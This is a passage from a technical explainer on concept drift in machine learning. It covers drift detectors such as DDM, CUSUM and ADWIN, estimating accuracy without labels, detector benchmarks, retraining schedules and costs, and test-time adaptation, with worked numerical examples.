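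They also tested the algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal on an artificial signal whose smoothness varied over time. The algorithm's mean squared error was about 0.51 at every noise level, which suggests that most of the error came from using outdated data. With the least noise, the best wavelet method had an error of 0.007. The wavelet methods' advantage was less clear on 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, where the task was to choose a price model each month. Wavelets did better than a different adaptive-window method when only 1% of the data was available for comparing models, but slightly worse with 5%.

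### Sudden jumps

One large jump can make D close to 1, which makes a bound based on a constant drift rate useless. Adaptive windows work better because the learner can discard the examples from before the jump. With d = 10, √(d/r) falls to 0.1 only when r, the number of examples since the jump, reaches 1,000. If a large jump happens every 200 examples and the learner starts again each time, √(d/r) never falls below 0.22.

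Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, study the simpler task of following an average that jumps at unknown times. If the noise variance is 1, the mean of n observations has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the errors over a stretch of n observations add up to roughly ln n. For 10,000 observations, the total is about 75 with ten equal stretches and about 520 with 100. These totals assume that the learner knows when each jump happens. Gafni and colleagues prove that a learner without this knowledge can still keep the total proportional to the number of stretches times log T, where T is the total number of observations, and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

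Missing a jump can make the next one harder to notice. Suppose daily demand averages 100 for 50 days, then 120 for 50 days, then 110. A learner that misses the first jump averages the first 100 days together and gets 110, so comparing the periods before and after the second jump shows no difference. A test sensitive enough to catch every jump would also raise false alarms, causing the learner to discard good data. Missing a small or brief jump adds little error, and the method of Gafni and colleagues leaves some of these jumps undetected.

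### Contexts that return

If old conditions return, some old data become useful again. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies how well a learner can estimate an average that changes S times but takes only M different values. Over T observations, a learner that knows when the changes happen but discards its old data each time has a total absolute error of order √(ST). If it also knows which value has returned and reuses the earlier observations of that value, the total is of order √(MT). With a million observations, 900 changes and four values, √(ST) is 30,000 and √(MT) is 2,000.

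A real learner has to work out when a change happened and which value returned, so it will store some observations under the wrong value and repeat the error each time it reuses them. Gafni and colleagues limit how much any stored stretch of observations can influence later predictions. They prove that their method achieves the lower total, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of changes is at most of order √T, or about 1,000 changes in a million observations. When changes are much more frequent, no method can achieve it, because recognising each change takes time.

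The method was also tested on recordings from an electronic nose exposed to three concentrations of a chemical. It had a lower total error than starting again after each detected change, and beat an average that gave older readings less weight.

Reusing stored contexts helps less when a rule is quick to relearn. In six standard artificial streams, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rows, and *Recall or Relearn?* found that reuse raised it by only 0.1 percentage points.

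### Late and missing outcomes

The window formula assumes that the learner sees each outcome before the next prediction. If outcomes arrive L steps late, even the newest labelled example is L steps old. As *DT-GOL* (2026) puts it, the model remains "anchored to the historical distribution". The error is then roughly

√(d/r) + (r + L)D.

The best window is still 630, but the delay adds LD to the bound. For a bank that makes 1,000 two-year loans a month, L is 24,000. To keep LD below 0.1, D would have to be below about 0.000004. Retraining more often or choosing a better window wouldn't reduce LD.

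Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs*, prove a more general result for losses that are convex in the parameters, as in linear and logistic regression. They compare the learner's total loss with that of a moving sequence of parameters chosen in hindsight. Over any interval of n steps, the difference is at most of order

√(B(B + P)(n + total delay)),

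apart from logarithms, a scale factor and smaller terms. B is the width of the allowed range of parameters, and P is how far the comparison parameters move during the interval. If every outcome is L steps late, the total delay is about nL, so the bound is √(1 + L) times as large as without delay. A delay of 24 steps makes it five times as large.

Some outcomes may never arrive. *SiameseDuo++* (2025) considers streams in which people can label only a small share of the objects, such as 1%. If the learner sees a random share q of outcomes, a window of r steps contains qr labelled examples, and the best achievable bound becomes 1.89 × (dD/q)^(1/3). With q at 1%, the best window in our example covers about 2,900 steps but contains only 29 labels, and the bound rises from 0.19 to 0.88, too high to be useful.

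The learner may do better by choosing which objects to label. Hanneke and colleagues give a version of their method that requests only some outcomes, and bound how many it needs. A lender has less choice, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its labelled cases aren't a random sample, so the formula with q doesn't apply to them.

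## Detecting change

An adaptive window stops growing when recent outcomes conflict with older ones, so it already detects change to some extent. Most models in use don't relearn after every case, so their owners need a separate way to detect change, called a drift detector. Some detectors track the model's mistakes, which requires knowing the outcomes. Others track only how the features or the model's scores change over time, so they work without outcomes but miss some changes.

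### Following the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one of the best-known detectors in 2004, the drift detection method or DDM. After i cases with an observed error rate of p_i, the standard error is s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). As long as nothing changes, p_i + s_i should fall as cases accumulate. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when this sum was lowest, and then applies two rules:

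- warning if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- alarm if p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

After an alarm, a new model learns from the cases since the warning.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases, so the alarm level is 12.8%. The true error rate then rises to 13%. Because p_i is an average over all cases so far, it climbs slowly. If we ignore chance, the alarm comes after about 3,750 more cases. With 10,000 earlier cases, it would come after about 2,600, because the old error rate is known more precisely. With 100,000, it would take about 6,800, because the old cases dominate the average.

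The Page-Hinkley test doesn't let a long good record hide a recent bad one. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that it is mathematically equivalent to the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that factories use for quality control. Let x_i be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Then

U_i = max(0, U_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − K), with an alarm if U_i > H.

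Here μ₀ is the normal error rate, and K is half the smallest rise that the owner wants to detect quickly. For a rise from 10% to 13%, K is 0.015, so each mistake adds 0.885 to U and each correct prediction subtracts 0.115. U drifts down and stays near zero while the error rate is 10%, but climbs by an average of 0.015 per case when the rate is 13%.

H sets the trade-off between speed and false alarms. By a standard approximation, an H of 10 gives an average delay of about 470 cases and a false alarm about every 4,000 cases. Doubling H raises the delay to about 1,100 cases but makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer. Quality engineers use such estimates to choose H. Franck and colleagues note that papers on concept drift mostly set μ₀ to the average of all cases so far, including the current one, so μ₀ itself rises after a change.

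ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, requires neither a normal error rate nor a fixed time scale. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the average error in the older and newer parts, for many possible places to split them. If the averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it raises an alarm and drops the older part. The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ cases, n is their sum, and δ limits the rate of false alarms. With δ at 5% and two equal parts, a jump from 10% to 30% exceeds ε once the window holds about 530 cases, but a rise to 13% takes about 33,000. A version that takes the variance of the errors into account, common in software, needs fewer than half as many for the small rise.

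### How many labels it takes

These delays are long partly because a small rise is hard to see with any method. Suppose the owner knows that the normal error rate is p₀ and tests once whether it has risen to p. By the formula in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, the number of labelled cases required is

n = p₀(1 − p₀) × {[z_α + z_β √(p(1 − p)/(p₀(1 − p₀)))] / (p − p₀)}².

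For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. A rise from 10% to 13% then takes 670 labelled cases. A rise to 11% takes about 5,700, and a rise to 20% only 69. (The calculation replaces the binomial distribution of the number of mistakes with a normal one, as NIST's *Sample sizes required* also does in its derivation.)

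If people label only 1% of objects, 670 labels cover 67,000 objects, and late outcomes add to the wait.

Detecting a change takes fewer labelled patients if we know which group it affects. A rise in the error rate from 10% to 13% might come entirely from one tenth of the patients, whose error rate rose from 10% to 40%. In that case, 13 labelled patients from this group are enough for the same test.

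A model's forecasts can also become too extreme without raising the error rate of its yes-or-no answers, as happened when hospitals changed how they measured a feature. Franck and colleagues therefore propose a CUSUM chart for calibration, based on how much better an adjusted forecast fits the outcomes than the original does. The adjustment turns a forecast x into δx^γ/[δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ], where δ here shifts the odds and γ makes forecasts more or less extreme. For a neural network that distinguished photos of vehicles from photos of animals, the best values were δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, which turn a forecast of 99% into 66%.

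### Comparing features without labels

An object's features are usually known long before its outcome, and a two-sample test can show whether the features of old and new objects could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature. It compares the shares of old and new objects that fall below each value of the feature, and takes the largest gap. With n objects in each sample and a 5% significance level, the test signals a change if that gap exceeds 1.36√(2/n), which is about 6 percentage points for 1,000 objects.

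Testing features one at a time misses some changes. If two features used to rise together and one now falls as the other rises, each can still have the same distribution as before. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) says that people can hardly notice such a change without a computer.

The maximum mean discrepancy compares old and new objects on all features together. It is the largest difference between a function's average on old objects and its average on new ones, across a large family of smooth functions of the features. The choice of family determines which changes produce a large difference. In *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024) instead learn the functions with a neural network, trained to give similar outputs for objects from the same short period and different outputs for objects from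 periods far apart.

A third option is to test the classifier that estimates importance weights on objects it was not trained on. If nothing has changed and the test set has equal numbers of old and new objects, the classifier should tell them apart correctly about half the time. On 1,000 test objects, an accuracy above 52.6% would be evidence of change. The features must not include dates or running case numbers, because the classifier could use them to separate any two periods.

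All these methods give results that are harder to interpret when there are many features. Webb and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces the overall distance between two distributions, so in large tables many small differences push it close to its maximum of 1. They instead measure the change in a few features at a time.

Monitoring the model's confidence avoids this problem, because it reduces each object to one number. It also ignores changes in features that the model doesn't use. But it misses the change when patients whom the model scores correctly are replaced by patients to whom it wrongly gives the same scores, because the distribution of scores stays the same.

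### Two worlds with the same features

No method of this kind can detect a pure conditional shift. Suppose a clinic's model uses only one feature, whether a patient has a cough, and flags everyone who does.

| | Share of patients | Sick in world A | Sick in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| No cough | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The model is wrong about 15% of patients in world A and 45% in world B. Any set of records without outcomes is exactly as probable in one world as in the other. A detector computes its answer from those records, and possibly random numbers, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. If it gives false alarms 5% of the time in world A, it detects a change to world B 5% of the time. Adding more patients doesn't change this, and neither does adding the model's scores, because the model computes them from the cough.

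Experiments support this argument. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) made artificial changes to seven real datasets. ABCD(X), a detector that uses only features, caught 96% of the sudden changes made by shuffling the order of the features, but none of those made by relabelling one class as another and leaving the features alone.

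STUDD, a detector that tracks how well a second model imitates the first, caught 41% of the relabellings without direct access to outcomes. This doesn't refute the argument, because the first model kept learning from new outcomes throughout the experiment, so its behaviour could reflect them. STUDD also scored only 0.11 out of 1 on a combined measure of recall and precision, so many of its correct detections may have been luck.

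The argument depends on P(X) staying the same, but real changes often affect P(X) as well. In the lender's example, recessions changed the default rates and the unemployment figure together. A shift in the features may be a useful sign that P(Y|X) has changed too, but only for someone who already knows that the two tend to change together.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Owners often want to know how accurate the model is on the new objects, not just whether something has changed. Garg and colleagues proved that every such estimate also relies on an assumption about the new P(Y|X). Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and under either one the owner can estimate the new error rate by reweighting the errors on source data.

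The assumptions behind confidence-based methods are harder to recognise. The simplest method estimates the model's accuracy as its average confidence, which is correct if the scores are still calibrated on the target. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a threshold on labelled source data so that the share of objects scoring below it equals the model's error rate. ATC then estimates the error rate on the target as the share of target objects below the same threshold.

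Suppose a model chooses among ten diagnoses. On the source it is 85% confident for 80% of patients and 60% confident for the rest, and its scores are calibrated, so its accuracy is 80%. Any threshold between 60% and 85% then works for ATC. On the target, half of the patients get the lower score. Here are two possibilities:

| | Scores still calibrated | Scores now too high |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 85% confidence | 85% | 60% |
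| Accuracy at 60% confidence | 60% | 40% |
| True accuracy | 72.5% | 50% |
| Estimate from average confidence | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| ATC estimate | 50% | 50% |

Each method is right in one column and far off in the other, and the unlabelled patients look the same in both.

Across standard image and language datasets, Garg and colleagues found ATC's estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The target data included corrupted photos, newly collected versions of old test sets, and new subgroups of familiar classes. Blurring a photo of a dog doesn't change its correct label, so such tests contain little conditional shift, and neural networks are seldom still calibrated on them, which favours ATC over average confidence. The results are weak evidence of how well ATC works on census tables, where the dependence itself often differs between places. In the example above, about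 30 labelled patients would usually be enough to tell an accuracy of 72.5% from one of 50%.

### Changes that do no harm

A detector can correctly flag a change that requires no action. With a million objects in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at a gap of 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the share of old patients rises from 20% to 20.3%, and the model is wrong about 20% of old patients and 10% of young ones. The test will almost certainly raise an alarm, although the model makes only three more mistakes per 10,000 patients.

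This alarm is statistically correct, since the distribution did change. The test checks for any difference at all, and with enough data it nearly always finds one. Webb and colleagues argue that where drift is continual, a detector should always flag it, and that measuring the drift is more useful. An owner can also test for a change that matters, such as the error rate rising by more than one percentage point.

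As with the school portraits, a rise in error may only mean the new cases are harder. A change in P(Y|X) may not affect decisions. If a lender rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 12%, a rise in risk from 4% to 5% doesn't change its decision.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, tries to tell a new mix of objects from a new dependence. Let Z record whether a case is old or new. The information that features and outcome together give about Z divides into two parts:

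I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

Oda trains one classifier to guess the period from the features and another to guess it from the features and the outcome. If the outcome improves the guess, the second part is positive, which means P(Y|X) has changed. If only the first part is positive, the mix of objects has changed and the old rule may still be right. When the two periods hardly overlap, as when a hospital switches from treating only adults to treating only children, the method reports that it cannot compare them.

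The drawback is that the second part needs outcomes. When Oda delayed the outcomes by 1,000 cases, the method detected changes in the dependence 1,000 cases later. The delay did not affect how it detected changes in the features.

### Checking every day

Repeated tests produce another kind of false alarm. An owner who tests a fresh batch every day at the 5% level gets a false alarm about every 20 days, and has less than a 1% chance of getting through 100 days without one. Oda shows that when the change in the dependence was close to the alarm level, repeated tests reached a firm verdict in 63% of runs, with the verdicts split about evenly between retraining and leaving the model alone.

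Sequential tests let people check for change as often as they like. They work by betting against the claim that nothing has changed. For example, a bettor might start with $1 and multiply it by 1.3 after each mistake the model makes and by 87/90 (about 0.967) after each correct prediction. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 87/90 = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that fair bets ever turn $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long they go on. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the error rate stays at 10%.

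If the error rate is 13% from the start, the money reaches $20 after about 670 cases on average, similar to the single test. A later change takes longer to detect. After 1,000 cases at the old error rate, the bettor typically has just over a cent left and needs about 1,600 cases at the new rate to reach $20. Topping the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that fixes the delay, and is almost exactly the Page-Hinkley test with an H of 10. But it also loses the lifetime guarantee, which is why that test raises a false alarm about every 4,000 cases. Oda instead starts new bets at intervals and divides the 5% among them. In experiments, a single continuous bet raised no false alarms but took 20% longer than repeated testing to detect real changes.

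A conformal martingale is a similar bet that doesn't need a known error rate. Each new object gets a score for how strange it is, such as its distance from the most similar earlier objects, and a rank among all the scores so far. If the order of the objects carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The bettor wins if strange objects arrive more often than that. The bet detects only changes in P(X) if the score depends only on features, but it can respond to a change in P(Y|X) if the score also depends on the outcome, for example on how low a probability the model gave it. WATCH, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, weights the ranks so that a mild covariate shift doesn't trigger an alarm.

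The same reasoning gives a confidence sequence, a range for the error rate that the owner updates after every case. The owner tests each possible error rate with its own bet and keeps the rates whose bets have never reached $20. With 95% probability, every one of these ranges contains the true error rate, provided that the rate is constant. After 1,000 cases at a 10% error rate, an ordinary 95% interval is about ±1.9 points and is valid for only one check. A confidence sequence allows repeated checks but is wider, roughly ±2.9 points at best. If the owner can tolerate an error rate of 12%, the alarm goes off only when the whole range lies above 12%, so neither trivial changes nor daily checks cause many false alarms.

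### How detectors compare

Three evaluations from 2026 show how far common detectors fall short of these ideals. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested three detectors on the errors that three types of model made on an artificial stream with gradual changes. Hoeffding trees are decision trees that grow as data arrive, and the adaptive version replaces branches that have become inaccurate.

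| Model | Detector | Changes missed | Average delay (cases) | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| | CUSUM | 60% | 2,858 | 91,195 |
| | DDM | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 20% | 603 | 6,846 |
| | CUSUM | 40% | 975 | 70,801 |
| | DDM | 40% | 711 | 1,408 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 30% | 405 | 4,365 |
| | CUSUM | 30% | 841 | 28,891 |
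| | DDM | 80% | 358 | 23,130 |

DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes, so a detector's performance with one model is a poor guide to its performance with another. The delays can also mislead because they cover only detected changes. For example, DDM has the shortest delay in the table in the one setting where it missed 80% of changes.

In the full benchmark of ten detectors and 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but responded slowly. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

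Oda's comparison used artificial streams of 20,000 cases, most with a change halfway through.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on the hardest stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Classifier on features only | 0% | All pure changes in P(Y\|X) | 1,000 |
| WATCH, rebuilt by Oda | 20% | 60% on the hardest stream | 34–5,506 |
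| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda designed both the winning method and the test, and zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The other rows are still informative. The detectors that track errors also raised alarms when only the mix of objects had changed. When Oda made Page-Hinkley strict enough to raise no false alarms on unchanging streams, it missed every change on the hardest stream. No setting Oda tried eliminated DDM's false alarms on unchanging streams.

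Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on real data, tuning each one on six datasets before testing it on the seventh. Two lesser-known detectors, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. Both compare recent errors with earlier ones, and each detected 58% of sudden relabellings. ADWIN detected 47% and DDM 21%. GMA detected all of them, but 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. Even for SEED and STEPD, more than three-quarters of alarms were false when the relabelling was gradual.

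Page-Hinkley was among the worst detectors in this evaluation, catching 7% of sudden relabellings, but it performed reasonably well in the other two. The evaluations used different settings, models and definitions of a correct alarm, so it is hard to say which result would apply to a new problem. All of these figures may be optimistic, because the main tests supplied every outcome immediately after the prediction. Cerqueira and colleagues also put the records in random order before adding a change, which removed the seasons and trends that might cause false alarms in real use.

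Much of the older evidence is weaker still, because researchers often judged a detector by the accuracy of a model rebuilt after each alarm. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) warns that this accuracy doesn't reliably reflect the quality of detection. For example, Gama and colleagues used DDM to choose the training data for a decision tree on Australian electricity prices. Its error on the final day was 10.4%, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all earlier data. The result shows that recent data were better for training, but not that DDM detected real changes, because nobody knows when the market changed. A detector with many false alarms might also have selected recent data and achieved a similar improvement.

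## Adapting a model to change

When a detector raises an alarm, the simplest response is to discard old examples and refit the model to a window of recent ones. Theory can give the best window size if the drift rate is known, but that rate is rarely known. The FLORA programs of Widmer and Kubat therefore adjust the window size by monitoring their own results.

### Forgetting and remembering

FLORA2 learns short rules, such as "small and red", that cover the positive examples in its window. After each new example, it checks its recent accuracy and the number of positive examples its rules cover per condition. "Small and red" has two conditions, so if it covers ten examples, it covers five per condition.

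| Ratio and accuracy | Change to the window |
|---|---|
| Ratio below 1.2, or accuracy below 70% and falling | Shrinks by 20% |
| Ratio above 8 and accuracy above 70% | Shrinks by one example |
| Ratio above 4 and accuracy above 70% | Stays the same size |
| Anything else | Grows by one example |

A low ratio suggests drift because the rules need many conditions when the window mixes examples of the old and new patterns. If FLORA2 detects signs of drift five times in a row, it shrinks a window of 50 examples to about 19.

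Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on artificial objects whose hidden rule changed after every 40 examples. Accuracy fell sharply at each change but soon returned to close to 100%. When the old and new rules overlapped for up to 200 examples, FLORA2 usually recovered shortly after the changeover ended.

FLORA3 stores old rules. When it detects possible drift, it picks the stored rules that best match the current window, refits them to the examples there, and adopts them if they are simpler than the current ones. In a test that cycled through three hidden rules three times, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 once the rules began to repeat. But it did worse than FLORA2 when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old rule that didn't apply.

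### Noise or change?

A single mistake isn't enough to tell whether the dependence has changed or the mistake is due to noise. As with drift detectors, a program that reacts faster to change also has more false alarms, and each false alarm makes it throw away good data.

FLORA3 stops using a rule after just one counterexample. FLORA4 instead computes an 80% confidence interval for each rule's accuracy and keeps the rule if that interval lies entirely above the interval for the predicted class's frequency. For example, a rule that is right on 18 of 20 examples has an interval of roughly 78% to 96%, so FLORA4 keeps it if half of all examples belong to the class it predicts.

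FLORA4 reacted a little more slowly than FLORA3 at first but regained high accuracy sooner, even without noise. FLORA3 took longer to recover because a leftover example from the old context can stop it from accepting a good new rule. FLORA4's advantage was larger when 10% of the training labels were wrong. All of these tests used artificial data, and Widmer and Kubat chose the thresholds by hand.

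### Letting several models vote

A weighted ensemble keeps several models, perhaps trained on different periods, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. A simple version halves a model's weight after each mistake. Suppose an old model has made ten fewer mistakes than a new one, so its weight is 1,024 times as large. After a change, the old model is wrong 40% of the time and the new one 10%. The old model now makes 0.3 more mistakes per case on average, so the two weights become equal after about 33 cases.

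If the old model had a lead of 1,000 mistakes, another model would need over 3,000 cases to catch up. Keeping every model's weight above, say, a thousandth of the largest prevents this. A much higher floor, such as a quarter, brings back the problem with noise, because two unlucky mistakes would cancel the best model's lead.

Dynamic Weighted Majority, a well-known ensemble method, reweights its member models, while Adaptive Random Forest replaces decision trees affected by drift. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 100 studies and concludes that adaptive ensembles consistently outperform fixed models. It adds that the field lacks standard benchmarks, and a fixed model is easy to outperform after a change.

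In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) object that adaptive learners don't account for the resources adapting requires and can't reverse a harmful update. The objection about reversal seems too strong for weighted ensembles, where an old model can regain its weight. Not accounting for resources is a real limitation for a hospital or bank that has to check every new model before using it.

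### What retraining is worth

Many organisations use a frozen model and replace it from time to time. They can do this on a fixed schedule, after an alarm, or when the expected savings exceed the cost. The 2023 paper *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* calls the loss from keeping an old model its staleness cost.

Suppose a bank checks 10,000 transactions a month and each mistake costs $10. A new model is wrong on 10% of transactions in its first month. Its error rate then rises by one percentage point a month, so the monthly cost of mistakes rises by $1,000 a month. Retraining costs $20,000.

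| Retrain every | Retraining cost per month | Staleness cost per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 3 months | $6,667 | $1,000 | $7,667 |
| 6 months | $3,333 | $2,500 | $5,833 |
| 12 months | $1,667 | $5,500 | $7,167 |

If retraining costs C and the monthly staleness cost grows by D each month, retraining every k months costs an average of C/k + D(k − 1)/2 per month. This average is lowest at k = √(2C/D), which is 6.3 months for the bank. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would be twice as long.

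The same reasoning applies to a sudden change. A jump in the error rate from 10% to 13% costs the bank $3,000 a month. If a new model restores the old rate, it pays for itself in about seven months. But if the transactions have become harder and even a new model would be wrong on 12%, retraining saves only $1,000 a month and takes 20 months to pay off. A detector that tracks the error rate can't distinguish these cases, because the rate rises to 13% in both.

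In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast these savings instead of assuming them. They record how well each past model did on each later period, fit a simple regression to those results, and use it to predict the accuracy of the current model and future models. They then compare cautious estimates of the total cost with and without retraining, and choose the option with the lower estimate.

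On Australian electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained when the cost of retraining was high, and retrained 5.6 times on average when it was low. The new method retrained 0.1 times and 2.5 times, respectively. ADWIN, which ignores this cost, retrained once in each setting, which was too often when the cost was high and too rarely when it was low. The new method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, although the margin was tiny on some of them.

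Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods never retrains more than T − √(C/D) times, where D here is the most that data one period newer can save per period. For the bank, this limit is seven retrainings a year. The limit is loose, since a bank that starts the year with a month-old model and plans only 12 months ahead should retrain only once.

### Schedules against alarms

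*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 runs with frozen models. In most of the main comparisons, retraining on a fixed schedule worked better than retraining in response to alarms, even though a schedule may retrain a model when nothing has changed. In the artificial streams, a linear model made 10,000 predictions, and the dependence changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows average accuracy after the change.

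| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors exceed 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual change. Alarms did better only when the dependence kept switching, and that advantage could be due to chance.

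The comparison is somewhat biased against alarms. The normal error rate was about 24%, and the threshold policy averaged the latest 200 errors, which gives a standard error of 3 percentage points. The threshold of 27% was only about one standard error above normal, so frequent false alarms were to be expected. Retraining was also strictly limited, so false alarms could use up the few retrainings allowed. When retraining took longer, the threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%, because it couldn't start a new retraining while another was under way and so still had some left when the change came.

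Dasari found a much larger effect from updating the model a little after every example. With these updates, accuracy on the artificial streams was about 77% under every policy, including never retraining. None of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. The result is for a linear model that learns each outcome immediately. A bank with two-year loans can't update its model this way, and small updates may work differently in a large neural network.

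Retraining can also do harm. If a broken sensor causes the errors, a new model will learn from the faulty readings. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows, for simple shifts, that repeated retraining can settle on a poor solution when the model influences its own data. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore allow retraining only when a detector has raised an alarm, enough outcomes are available, and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise, the system alerts a person. Each new model must first pass a trial on live cases, and if it fails, the system returns to the old model.

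This cautious policy did worse than simpler ones in some cases, although they had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. Across 13 data streams, policies with frequent retraining did best when retraining was cheap. At higher costs, the cautious policy beat scheduled retraining, retraining on alarm and no retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. It did worse than ordinary retraining on the stream with corrupted features, which was meant to show the value of going back to an old model. When one retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved results on 11 of 13 streams. Few organisations can retrain that cheaply, so the trial may still be worthwhile for most.

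### Which records to train on

Retraining a model also requires dividing the records into a training set and a validation set, which is used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that models perform better on later data when the records are split at random than when the most recent ones, such as the last 2 of 12 months, are held out for validation. On the industrial tables of the TabReD benchmark, the random split improved performance by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, even though splitting by time more closely resembles the task of predicting the future.

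They identify two causes, training lag and validation bias. Training lag means that the model never learns from the latest two months, which are probably the most like the months to come. Removing the lag while keeping the same validation set improved three representative models by 1.62% on average. Validation bias occurs when the validation data are much closer in time to the training data than the future cases will be, which leads to choosing settings that work only for a short time. Reducing this difference improved results by 0.59%.

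Cai and Ye therefore train on the newest records and validate on older ones, keeping the gap between training and validation similar to the gap between training and use. In the example, the model could train on months 3 to 12 and validate on months 1 and 2. This works if going back two months changes the data about as much as going forward two months. Validating on the past instead of the future reduced performance by 0.91%, less than the gain from removing the lag. The average improvement was 2.18%, about the same as with a random split, but results varied much less from run to run.

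These findings don't justify testing the finished model on shuffled records. Cai and Ye still measured final performance on later data.

### Adapting without outcomes

Retraining needs recent outcomes. Test-time adaptation tries to manage without them by adjusting the model to the unlabelled objects it is predicting. *Tent* (2020) introduced the best-known method, which minimises the entropy of the predictions:

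H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. A prediction of 70% dog and 30% cat has an entropy of 0.61, and one of 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20.

Tent changes only a small part of the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each internal signal with a mean and a standard deviation, then multiply it by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the new photos, which alone can help if, for example, a new camera makes every photo darker. Tent then adjusts γ and β to lower the average entropy of a batch of predictions, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes.

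Minimizing entropy is meant to make the model more confident in answers that are mostly right, but a network that calls every photo a dog with 100% confidence also has an entropy of zero. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes this collapse into one class and a second failure, in which the network becomes more confident only by inflating its outputs. Both are more likely if the model was weak before adaptation. Errors can also build up, since each update starts from the model that the previous one produced.

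The usual protection is to ignore unreliable predictions. EATA, one of Tent's successors, updates the model only on objects with low-entropy predictions because learning from high-entropy ones can hurt, as *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) notes that such filters need settings that depend on the dataset and the model. These filters also can't remove predictions that are confident but wrong.

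Adaptation can harm a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on small photos with artificial damage such as blur. On a few mild kinds of damage, where the original model was already accurate, Tent did slightly worse than a method that only recalculated the means and standard deviations.

No method of this kind can correct a pure conditional shift. In the clinic example, the model gives coughing patients an 80% chance of being sick, when the true chance may be 80% or 20%. Tent would make the same update in both cases. If it raised the forecast to 95%, the squared error for these patients would rise from 0.52 to 0.72 when the true chance is 20%, and from 0.16 to 0.18 when it is 80%, since the original forecast was then already correct.

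### A few outcomes from the new place

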